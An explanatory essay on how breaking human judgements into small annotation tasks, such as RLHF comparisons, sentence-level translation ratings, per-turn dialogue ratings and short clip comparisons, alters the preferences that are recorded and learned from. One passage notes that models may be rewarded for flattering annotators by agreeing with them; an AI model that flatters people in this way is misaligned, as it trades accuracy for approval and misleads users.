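# How splitting annotation into small tasks changes the human preferences that are recorded

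## How human preferences are collected in small tasks

Companies train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgements. People read a model's outputs and record which one is better, or how good a single output is. Each recorded judgement is an annotation, and the person who makes it is an annotator, who may be a crowd worker, a contractor or a professional. The best-known training method of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can require more than a million annotations for one family of models, so developers usually buy them as short, separate tasks. An annotator compares two answers to one question, then two answers to another, and doesn't need to know how either choice will be used.

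People who run surveys, translation tests and online crowdsourcing projects split judgements up in similar ways. They all face the problem that the combined answers to the parts may differ from the answer the same people would give to the whole.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail how Meta collected preferences, though the model is old by the standards of the field. Meta started with a model that could already predict text and trained it to imitate good answers, including 27,540 that the company had commissioned. It then collected comparisons between answers.

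In Llama 2's procedure, annotators wrote the prompts themselves. Suppose an annotator types in one of the team's safety-test prompts, in which someone with $20,000 of credit-card debt wants a new car and asks how to handle it. Two variants of the model respond, with different settings for randomness so that the responses differ enough to be worth comparing. Say response A explains how to find a cheap car loan, and response B advises paying off the debt first. The annotator applies written criteria and has to pick one, with no option for a tie. The annotator also rates the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure".

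Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they also recorded whether each response was safe, and in 35% of the safety comparisons neither response was. Touvron and colleagues left out every comparison in which the chosen response was unsafe and the rejected one safe, because they believed people would prefer safer responses. That may be a sensible policy for a safety dataset, but it means the training data omitted some of the preferences annotators had expressed.

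Developers then use the stored choices to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and one response and outputs a number, which should be higher for responses that annotators would choose. The developers then no longer need a person for each judgement. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes a new training example. Later versions of Llama 2 added proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards higher-scoring outputs.

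As the chatbot changed, its outputs became less like those in the old comparisons, and a reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar outputs. So the team collected new comparisons every week, 1,418,091 in all.

### From choices to scores

The annotator only ever said "B rather than A", yet the reward model gives each response a score of its own. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

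P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the score. Suppose the car-loan answer A scores 0.5 and the pay-the-debt answer B scores 1.5. B's score is higher by 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that an annotator will choose B 73% of the time and A 27%. During training, the penalty for each real choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. If the annotator chooses B, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator chooses A, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions or the penalties, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

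Touvron and colleagues also used the strength ratings. They subtracted a margin from the score difference before applying the logistic function, with a larger margin when the annotator had marked a strong preference. With a margin of 1, the one-point lead in the example shrinks to zero, the probability falls to 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart.

This process loses a good deal of information about annotators' preferences. An even split between A and B produces a difference of zero whether every annotator found the answers about equal or two camps each felt strongly. The record also omits the reason for each choice. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, the AI researcher Lambert lists what a single score combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface.

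Llama 2's tests give some idea of how much usable information the recorded preferences contain. On comparisons held back from training, the helpfulness reward model scored the annotator's chosen response higher 80.7% of the time when the annotator had called it significantly better. The figure fell to 54.7% for responses rated "negligibly better/unsure", close to the 50% expected by chance, and was 63.2% across the whole helpfulness test set. Touvron and colleagues attribute the decline to the subjectivity of annotators and to the fine details that separate similar responses. Task design presumably also has the most influence on annotators' answers in these close comparisons.

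### Where the small task came from

Around the turn of the millennium, Amazon's website had tens of thousands of duplicate product listings, and its engineers gave up on writing software to find them all. IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited* describes a solution patented by Venky Harinarayan, an Amazon manager. A central computer divided the work into small units, such as 100 product pages for can openers, and sent them over the internet to people who worked in parallel. Amazon later sold the system to other businesses as Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers posted small jobs and workers did them for small fees.

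Amazon Web Services' launch statement, *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), gave identifying objects in photographs as its example of a suitable job, something children can do before they learn to speak. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, compared hiring a person through the service to calling a function on another computer, because the programmer's application sends a request and the service returns a result.

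Researchers call such jobs microtasks. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan define them as small units of work that people complete individually and that contribute to a larger goal. Their examples include fixing the punctuation in one sentence, rating how awkward it sounds, and organising a photo collection through a series of pairwise comparisons. People tend to do many microtasks in a row, so one can affect the next even when the requester treats them as unrelated. Cai and colleagues found that workers finished simple microtasks faster after others of the same type.

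Mechanical Turk attracted customers partly because the labor was cheap. IEEE Spectrum cites a 2017 paper that put the median wage on the site at about $2 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than $7.25. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site for a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 people signed up. Customers used it for surveys, content moderation and AI training. Because so many people were available at once, a job that would take one employee months could be finished in days.

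Small tasks are also easy to check, since several people can do the same one. AWS let customers of its data-labelling service set the number of workers who would label each item and a time limit in seconds. If each worker spots a duplicate listing 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three workers will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

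That check works because two listings either are duplicates or are not. Now suppose that 80% of people favour response B for the debt question. A majority of three annotators will again choose B about 90% of the time, but nobody in the minority has made a mistake. The vote has made B look more widely favoured than it is. Many of the methods for collecting preferences come from tasks with right answers, and majority voting is one of those that suit preferences badly.

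### Four ways to cut a judgement

Task decomposition means splitting one judgement into smaller ones that people make separately and someone later recombines. A developer can do this in four main ways, which the debt question can illustrate.

| Cut | What it could mean for the debt question | A Llama 2 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the item | The annotator judges one sentence of the advice | Mostly uncut: a whole response, with the earlier conversation |
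| Missing background | The annotator does not know the asker's income, or whether the old car still runs | Partly cut: the annotator wrote the prompt but does not live with the result |
| Separate criteria | Different questions cover accuracy, tone and safety | Partly cut: separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, but one choice between the responses |
| Limited time | The annotator has 30 seconds | No time limit in the published procedure |

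When a judgement is split into parts, someone has to choose a rule for combining them, such as a sum of points, a majority vote, or a strict rule that rejects a response for any violation. The rule can change the verdict even if every annotator answers every question honestly. For example, if response A is friendlier and response B is more accurate, the winner depends on how much weight someone chose to give friendliness.

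A single RLHF comparison is a microtask in that one person can do it alone, in a short sitting, without knowing the larger job. But it involves much more material than a microtask such as labelling a photograph. Llama 2's examples averaged about 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), counting the conversation so far and one response, and the annotator chose the better response overall.

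Collecting preferences is more complicated in conversations, which averaged 3.9 turns in Llama 2's preference data. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that covers practice up to 2026, explains that developers usually collect a preference only on the last prompt, though some collect one on every response and continue the conversation from the chosen answer. In the second arrangement, the annotator sees each reply in full but judges it before anyone can see how the conversation continues, so the conversation is still split into separate judgments.

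Background is just as hard to classify. An annotator who wrote the debt prompt knows better than a stranger would what it was meant to ask, but may have no debts and no plans to buy a car. Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers. People may reward a model for agreeing with them. Having someone else compare the answers might reduce that flattery, but it would also remove more of the background.

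### What people chose and what they would favour

The recorded preference, the answer that ends up in the dataset, can differ from what the same person would favour with full information and plenty of time. Someone skimming the two responses might choose A because it deals directly with buying a car and looks well organised, but choose B after working out the interest on $20,000. The quick answer may be a constructed preference, formed during the task from whatever stands out at that moment, rather than a distortion of an opinion the person already held.

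Lambert's lecture connects this to older arguments in economics. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference differ, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. Lambert also cites the 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern that is used to justify a single score in RLHF. It shows that one numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few consistency conditions. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. If people favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores can reproduce all three choices.

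The answer format also affects what is recorded. A five-point scale with "tie" in the middle lets annotators say that two responses are about the same. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used in early work on its Claude models forced them to favor one. Developers then typically reduce ratings on either scale to a chosen response and a rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the response was rated better than the alternative on the screen, so both responses to the debt question could be bad advice.

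More thought has no natural stopping point, so the considered preference can't simply be treated as the true one and the recorded preference as a flawed copy. Another fact or a persuasive colleague might reverse the answer again, and somebody has to decide which facts the annotator sees. For some outputs, the first reaction is also a large part of what matters. Lambert opens a lecture by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and it is hard to see why an hour's study would settle that with more authority than a first reading. The quality of debt advice, however, depends on what happens to the person who follows it, so there is much more reason to trust the slower judgement, though it can still be wrong.

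The developer's preferences also get into the record. To join the Llama 2 project, candidates took four tests, one of which had 31 questions about the quality and ranking of responses. They passed that test if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26 questions. This helps keep annotation consistent, but it also screens out some people who would have chosen differently.

### Specialists, code and AI labels

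Amazon permanently shut Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). By then, companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific were recruiting people to train models, as The Next Web reported in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The same article cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, who found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks, so some of the labels sold as human were evidently produced by AI.

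According to Lambert's textbook, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models. A developer signs a contract with a supplier, agrees on long, detailed instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Mathematics and coding work is in such demand that buyers have to book it weeks ahead. Besides comparisons, developers now pay people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

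Hiring specialists changes who answers, but it doesn't by itself let them see more of the question. A doctor given one paragraph of a case and two minutes to judge it must still do so without seeing the rest.

Some labels now need no annotator. For a mathematics problem, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and record the correct one as preferred. If a prompt asks for a reply entirely in lower case, a few lines of code can check whether the model complied. Rubrics, fixed lists of criteria that often carry points, apply the same approach to qualities that code cannot test, and a person or another AI model can do the scoring. Twenty narrow questions take a person much longer than one broad question. An AI model can answer the extra questions at little expense, so the switch to machine labels probably encourages developers to split judgements more finely.

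Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI-generated labels or ready-made reward models. The leading laboratories have not disclosed how they mix human and AI preferences in their latest models, and they rarely publish their instructions to annotators. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but the document later went offline and Lambert had to recover a copy. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders studying how small tasks affect preferences therefore have to rely largely on older datasets and researchers' own experiments.

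## Judging parts of a text instead of the whole

Some of the clearest evidence on judging parts of a text comes from translation, where for years raters mostly judged single sentences in random order. This was partly for efficiency, since a rater who reads a whole article and gives one verdict could have given a verdict on every sentence in it. Translation software also worked one sentence at a time, so if its sentences fit together well, that was luck, and researchers didn't want luck to affect the scores.

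In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft ran a test of this kind on Chinese-to-English news. Bilingual crowd workers scored the company's machine translations about as highly as those by professional translators, and the team reported "human parity". In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) used the same translations to test whether raters would still see no difference if they could read the whole article.

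### The same translators, by sentence and by article

Läubli and colleagues asked raters to compare a professional's translation with the machine's, and allowed ties. Each rater compared some single sentences and some whole articles, from a pool that averaged about eight sentences an article. Some raters saw the Chinese source and judged adequacy, meaning which translation expressed the original better. Others saw only the English and judged fluency, meaning which text was better English.

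The raters were professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience, and four of them worked on each question. To catch careless work, the team scrambled the words of one translation in a few items. Raters never preferred the scrambled version, though they rated six of these 168 items as ties.

| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 103 | 19 | 86 |
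| Adequacy | Article | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| Fluency | Article | 44 | 57 | 99 |

When judging adequacy, raters chose the human translation in 86 of the 189 sentence comparisons that weren't ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. When they compared whole articles, they chose it in 104 of the 178 comparisons that weren't ties, a statistically significant preference. With ties included, raters chose the machine translation in 50% of sentence comparisons and 37% of article comparisons.

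The human share of untied comparisons rose from 45.5% to 58.4%, a gap of about two and a half standard errors if every rating is treated as independent. The ratings aren't quite independent, because more than one rater judged the same texts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Comparing the two shares directly matters because a significant result next to a non-significant one doesn't prove that the two differ.

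The team also had to drop the sentence ratings of four people who had seen some of the same sentences inside articles. That left only two adequacy raters with usable results for both sentences and articles. Both shifted towards the human translation when they rated articles, but by very different amounts. One favoured the machine by 59 to 42 on sentences and by 26 to 24 on articles. The other split 44 to 44 on sentences and favoured the human translation by 25 to 10 on articles.

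On fluency, raters preferred the human translation both when they compared sentences (106 of 172 untied comparisons) and when they compared whole articles (99 of 143). From sentences to articles, the machine's share of all comparisons fell from 32% to 22%, ties rose from 17% to 29%, and the human share hardly changed. The individual results suggest that ties rose because the raters changed, not because whole articles make people less decisive. One of the two raters behind the sentence figures almost never called a tie, and was replaced for the articles by someone who called many. The only rater included in both sets of fluency figures called proportionally fewer ties on articles and chose the human translation more often.

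Raters agreed poorly with each other throughout. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. Läubli and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the high quality of the machine translations and the lack of guidance on how serious each type of error was. Reading the whole article changed the overall balance of the answers, but on adequacy, kappa was about as low for articles as for sentences.

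To find out what the sentence ratings had missed, the team looked at articles where those ratings were mixed but raters who saw the whole text clearly preferred the human translation. In one, a six-sentence piece about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" every time, while in the machine translation it appeared as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

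A longer study by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, found similar lapses, such as a cultural festival that became the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next sentence. It also found that reading whole articles doesn't automatically favour human translators. The team commissioned a second human translation, which the agency edited heavily for readability. Against this version, the machine's share on adequacy rose from 34.6% with sentences to 41.0% with articles. Most of the rise came from ties, which halved, and the human share went up too. With ties excluded, the machine's share barely changed, from about 43% to 45%. The edited translation had dropped some of the meaning in 62 of 150 sampled sentences, against 34 for the machine, so a human translation with enough faults can lose the advantage.

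In the same sample, a bilingual member of the team found errors that were visible only in context in 12 of the 150 machine-translated sentences, compared with 6 in the first human translation. Wrong words were far more common, appearing in 85 and 51 sentences. This leaves unclear why seeing whole articles matters. A few inconsistencies may bother readers a lot, or the rest of the article may help raters notice ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. If the second explanation is right, raters could judge sentences separately as long as they had enough background. If inconsistencies are the reason, the problem is harder to fix, because the fault isn't in any one sentence.

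### When the parts add up to the whole

Scores for the parts can stand in for a score of the whole if value is additive:

U(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th sentence, uᵢ(xᵢ) is its worth, and U(x) is the worth of the document. The formula has no term for how two sentences fit together, so the worth of one sentence can't depend on the others. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) states the condition for three or more parts in terms of choices. If two options share some parts, changing those parts in the same way in both must never reverse a person's preference between the options.

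Names break this condition. For example, a sentence could call the app either "WeChat Move" or "WeChat Move the Car". Both are fine on their own, but a reader will prefer whichever name the rest of the article uses.

Suppose raters give each of the machine translation's six sentences 0.80 and each of the human translation's 0.75. The machine translation scores higher on all six sentences, and the totals are 4.8 and 4.5. Now suppose each extra name for the same thing lowers the whole text's score by 0.5. The machine translation uses three names, two more than it needs, so its score falls to 3.8. The human translation uses one name and stays at 4.5, so it scores higher as a whole even though each of its sentences scored lower. Any penalty above 0.15 per extra name would put the human translation ahead.

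If the machine had used one name throughout, its article would have been worth 4.8 instead of 3.8, but its six sentences would still have scored 0.80 each. No formula that uses only those scores can produce both values, so neither more raters nor a better rule for combining the scores would help. A person or some software has to look at the whole text to detect the difference.

The real article was less clear-cut than the example. "Twitter Move Car" is wrong even in isolation, and a rater who saw the Chinese sentence could have marked it down, but a fluency rater saw only the English and had no reason to object.

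Adding up sentence ratings can still rank two translations correctly when value isn't additive, provided that one has much better sentences. If the machine translation had scored 0.40 on each sentence, it would have lost 2.4 to 4.5 even before counting the names. This is roughly why sentence ratings worked well enough for older, weaker systems. As the sentences improved, a larger share of the remaining difference lay in how they fit together, which sentence ratings couldn't capture.

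### The whole document on screen, one score per segment

The 2018 system is now obsolete, and language models can translate a whole article at once. In 2019 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual comparison, began letting raters see the surrounding document. Raters now usually see the full text but score each segment, a sentence or a paragraph, on a 100-point scale and highlight its errors. The document's score is the average of its segment scores. Researchers had tried asking for one score per document, but raters disagreed too much.

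As a compromise, raters can see the whole text but judge its parts. Results from WMT 2019, which Läubli and colleagues cite in their 2020 paper, gave an early hint that this might not be enough to reproduce judgments of whole texts. For translations from English into Czech, the gap between the human translation and one strong system was 11–22% when raters scored segments alone, 24% when they scored segments with the document in view, and 39% when they scored whole documents.

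Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested the compromise directly. They treat each segment's score as the score it would get in isolation plus an adjustment for context. If raters use that adjustment to record how coherent a document is, making the document less coherent should lower the scores. To test this, the team built documents that switched from one system's translation to another's between segments. The segments stayed in order, but names, terms and level of politeness could change from one to the next.

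Ten professional translators made 18,420 judgements of English-to-Korean translations. Korean often omits pronouns and marks politeness in its grammar, so a good translation of one sentence depends heavily on its neighbours. Segments averaged 85.56 points when raters saw them alone, 86.11 in ordinary documents and 86.93 in mixed documents. These differences were well inside the three-point margin that the team had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent, and the mixed documents scored slightly higher when they were expected to score lower. Raters also marked about the same number of errors in each condition, and no more of them near the joins.

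Kim and colleagues conclude that raters could perceive the inconsistency in mixed documents but had nowhere to record it. In a separate check, three people compared matched passages, one ordinary and one mixed, and said which read like the work of a single consistent translator. They picked the ordinary passage 87.3% of the time. In the main experiment, the scores that segments received in isolation explained 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents but only 20% for ordinary ones, so a coherent context did affect how people scored, although it didn't raise or lower the average score.

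That explanation is convincing but limited, because the check asked people which passage was consistent, not which one they preferred. Someone can notice that two translators worked on an article without minding much. To find out how much the inconsistency affects preferences, researchers would have to ask people which whole document they prefer, as Läubli and colleagues did in 2018. Kim and colleagues also tested only one language pair, one scoring method and one type of fault. Splicing together translations from different systems makes names and tone inconsistent, but it doesn't produce the wrong pronouns that a single system might write.

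Even so, the result should make people careful with new claims that models match human translators. In the ordinary documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 91.97 and the human translation 91.78. The model may well be as good as the translator, but this scoring method would probably have produced a similar tie even if the model's documents had been less consistent.

### Single turns and whole conversations

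Researchers can ask people to rate each of a chatbot's replies or the whole conversation. Some qualities can be judged only from the whole conversation. In *FACE* (2025), an evaluation method for assistants that recommend things, annotators rate every reply for relevance and interest. They rate efficiency once per conversation because it means suggesting something suitable within the first three exchanges, which can't be judged from a single reply.

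The most direct comparison of the two approaches is *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), which used chatbots that are now very old. Crowdworkers chatted with a bot for six turns each. In the per-turn version, two models each offered a reply, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In the per-dialogue version, workers read two finished conversations and said which speaker they would rather talk to at length.

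One pair was BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, and a model of the same size trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogue. Judging each turn separated the two more clearly than judging whole dialogues. BlenderBot won 93% of the time per turn and 70% per dialogue, and when the question was which sounded more human, the figures were 93% and 54%. Smith and colleagues suspect that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading it afterwards. If so, part of the difference came from taking part in the conversation rather than from the size of the unit.

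Another part of the difference came from the rule for combining choices about turns into a result for each conversation. The 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its rival, leaving out the first turn. Counting the same choices by individual turn gives BlenderBot 82%. So the fairest comparison with the 70% is probably 82%, which is still a clear difference.

When BlenderBot faced a much smaller version of itself, the per-turn method gave 49% and the per-dialogue method 56%. Each per-turn test used about 40 conversations, so that gap could easily be chance. Smith and colleagues found no method that was best for every pair of models, and suggest that judging whole conversations works better when the differences are subtle or appear only after several turns.

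In the per-turn method, the reply the worker chooses becomes part of the conversation, so the history soon contains replies from both models, a little like the mixed documents in the Korean experiment. Workers may therefore never see the repetition or contradictions that a model would produce over six turns on its own. The same can happen when developers collect preferences on every reply and continue from the chosen one.

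In a third version, the same worker rated every reply and then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Ratings of later replies predicted the final score better than ratings of earlier ones. This result is compatible with an additive model, whose formula allows later turns to count for more, but not with a plain average. The overall score may also be unreliable. If the last replies counted for more only because they were fresh in memory, that score was itself a constructed preference.

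*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) describes models that predicted whether people would rate a whole dialogue as good or bad. The models reached an F1 score of 0.73 (1 is perfect) using only information about individual turns, and 0.81 with added information about the dialogue as a whole. This suggests that individual turns contain much, but not all, of the information that affects how people rate a whole dialogue.

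Averages can also hide whether replies get better or worse over a conversation. In the role-play experiment in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people gave replies by a language model and replies by human authors similar average ratings on five of six qualities, including overall quality. But the model's replies got worse as the dialogue went on, while the human ones got slightly better, a difference that matters to anyone planning a long conversation.

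In *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of AI-generated conversations that mix text and images. Annotators rated each turn on four qualities and the whole conversation on five, including consistency of style and coverage of the crucial steps. Replies that scored well individually could still drift in style and leave out important steps over the whole conversation. But the two kinds of rating were clearly related, since models trained on either kind could predict the other. Prediction worked better from conversation ratings to turn ratings than the reverse. The same annotators rated the turns first and the whole conversation afterwards, which may have made the two sets of ratings more alike.

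There is still a good case for rating individual turns. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, argue that a few key turns may decide whether a user is satisfied, and that a score for the whole conversation dilutes them and can't show which reply went wrong. A developer trying to fix a chatbot needs to know which reply that was. But if a few turns do decide satisfaction, an average over all turns dilutes them too, so the argument supports collecting turn ratings more than it supports averaging them.

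Low agreement doesn't seem to be inevitable when people rate whole conversations, though it is a common objection to such ratings and did occur with documents in translation. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) describes a set of 467 conversations in which agreement on the overall impression was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The average across all the qualities that annotators rated, some for turns and some for whole conversations, was 0.44.

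Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional script writers to produce hundreds of natural dialogues, averaging about 11 turns, and collected 153,578 labels. Annotators judged one turn at a time and never rated a whole dialogue. They saw the conversation so far, the script writer's next turn and a model's next turn, and judged how similar the two turns were in content and style and whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation. Because the earlier turns came from the script, a model never had to continue from its own mistakes. Scores for reasonableness were fairly similar across models of very different ages and abilities. That could mean that all the models had become good at writing a reasonable next turn, or that a single reply is too small a sample to show the differences between them.

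Preference data for training has the same limitation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MUSIC* that widely used datasets mostly contain single-turn comparisons, or pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the final reply. Comparing two long conversations that differ throughout is much slower and more expensive. Lambert writes that developers often make each turn of a long conversation a separate training prompt.

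The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so anything that a shared conversation history adds to both cancels out. A reward model therefore can't learn from comparisons of final replies whether the earlier part of the conversation was good or bad, though it may learn something about this from other examples.

Li and colleagues tried to fill the gap with artificial data. They had one AI model play both user and assistant in pairs of conversations, and in one conversation of each pair they secretly altered the instructions at every turn to make the replies worse. They added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones. Replies picked by a reward model trained on the combined set led to better three-turn conversations than replies picked by one trained only on the ordinary pairs. But the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also written the artificial conversations,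 so the improvement may partly reflect that model's biases. No humans judged the finished conversations.

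## Judging short clips of behaviour

Before using human preferences to train chatbots, researchers used them to train programs that control simulated robots or play video games. Annotators compared short video clips, which left out how the program got into its situation and what happened afterwards. The meaning of their answers depends on whether they ignored the missing parts or guessed at them.

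### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known early experiments. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average. From these choices, software learned a reward function, which gives a number to each step of behaviour. A program, called an agent, was trained to collect as much of this predicted reward as it could, and the contractors then compared clips of its newer behaviour.

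In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the task's real reward. In seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons per game had more mixed results. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

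The team chose the clip length mainly to save annotators' time. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to work out what was happening, so the team used the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. Choosing the length this way doesn't show that people would have given the same answers after watching more. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to finish the first level, possibly because the clips were too confusing to judge.

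Researchers still disagree about how long clips should be. For *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers labelled 1.5-second clips (50 simulated steps) of a one-legged robot. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study of the same robot in which 50 steps were too few to judge its behaviour, so participants saw up to 200.

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore whether one player had more lives or had reached a later level. The contractors didn't follow this strictly. In the driving game Enduro, where the aim was to overtake cars, they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent learn.

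### Partial return and regret

The instruction to contractors matches an assumption in the training method, that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. Like a sum of sentence scores, it leaves out everything beyond the piece on screen. The method puts these sums into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two clips, r is the reward for one step, and Σr(σ) is the total reward over all the steps in clip σ.

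Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the formulas are:

regret(σ) = V\*(start) − (Σr(σ) + V\*(end))

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

V\* is the total reward an agent would collect from a given situation onwards if it acted as well as possible. V\*(start) is this total when the clip begins. The part in brackets adds the reward the agent earned during the clip to V\* at the end of the clip. Regret is V\*(start) minus the part in brackets. The second formula subtracts the first clip's regret from the second clip's because less regret is better.

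Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In clip one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In clip two, the car starts where it can't avoid a scrape, scrapes the wall and gets away. Suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 100:

| | Clip one | Clip two |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −1 |
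| Reward in the clip (partial return) | 0 | −1 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Clip one's partial return is 1 point higher, so the partial-return formula predicts that people will choose it with probability logistic(1), or about 0.73. Clip two has 100 points less regret, so the regret formula predicts that practically everyone will choose it. Most people would presumably choose clip two.

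The disagreement comes from where the clip stops. Suppose a third clip shows the first car hitting the wall. The clip starts at a value of −100, earns −100 and ends at 0. Its partial return is therefore −100, but its regret is zero because nothing could have prevented the crash by then. Regret counts the loss during the earlier steering, while partial return counts it at the crash. Over the whole drive, the car earns −100 and has a regret of 100, so both measures count the same loss. If annotators compared complete drives from the same starting point, the two formulas would predict the same preferences.

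When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the expected result of each action. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas the winning clip would be preferred under partial return.

### What perfect answers could reveal

Suppose annotators compared every possible pair of clips infinitely many times and always answered as either the regret formula or the partial return formula predicts. Knox and colleagues proved that a developer could always recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the real one if the answers followed the regret formula, but that this can fail in three situations if they followed the partial return formula.

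Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which behaviour is best when a task can take a varying number of steps. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step raises the total of every three-step clip by 6, so the predicted preferences between these clips stay the same. But the agent now gains 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, so it does best by never reaching it.

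Partial return can also fail if annotators answer without any randomness. For example, a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10 is better on average than a safe option worth 0, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. Annotators who look only at outcomes rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so no one can tell from their answers which prize was on offer.

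The third problem affects clips of a single step, which contain no information about how much later rewards should count compared with immediate ones.

These proofs are a good reason to want annotators who judge by regret, but they don't show that people actually do.

### How people judged a delivery van

To test the formulas on people, Knox and colleagues invented a task so that they would know its real reward, and taught it to workers on Mechanical Turk. A van drove around a ten-by-ten grid, gaining $50 if it reached its destination and losing $50 if it hit a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some squares had a coin that added $1 or a roadblock that subtracted $1. Workers practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812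 answers from 50 people.

They scored each formula with the penalty that developers use to train reward models, so lower scores are better. Guessing 50% every time gives an average penalty of 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which is equivalent to giving the person's actual answer a probability of roughly 54% and 57%. Regret therefore described people's answers better, but neither formula described them very well.

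There was also more direct evidence that people looked beyond the rewards in the clips. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, and the correlation was statistically significant.

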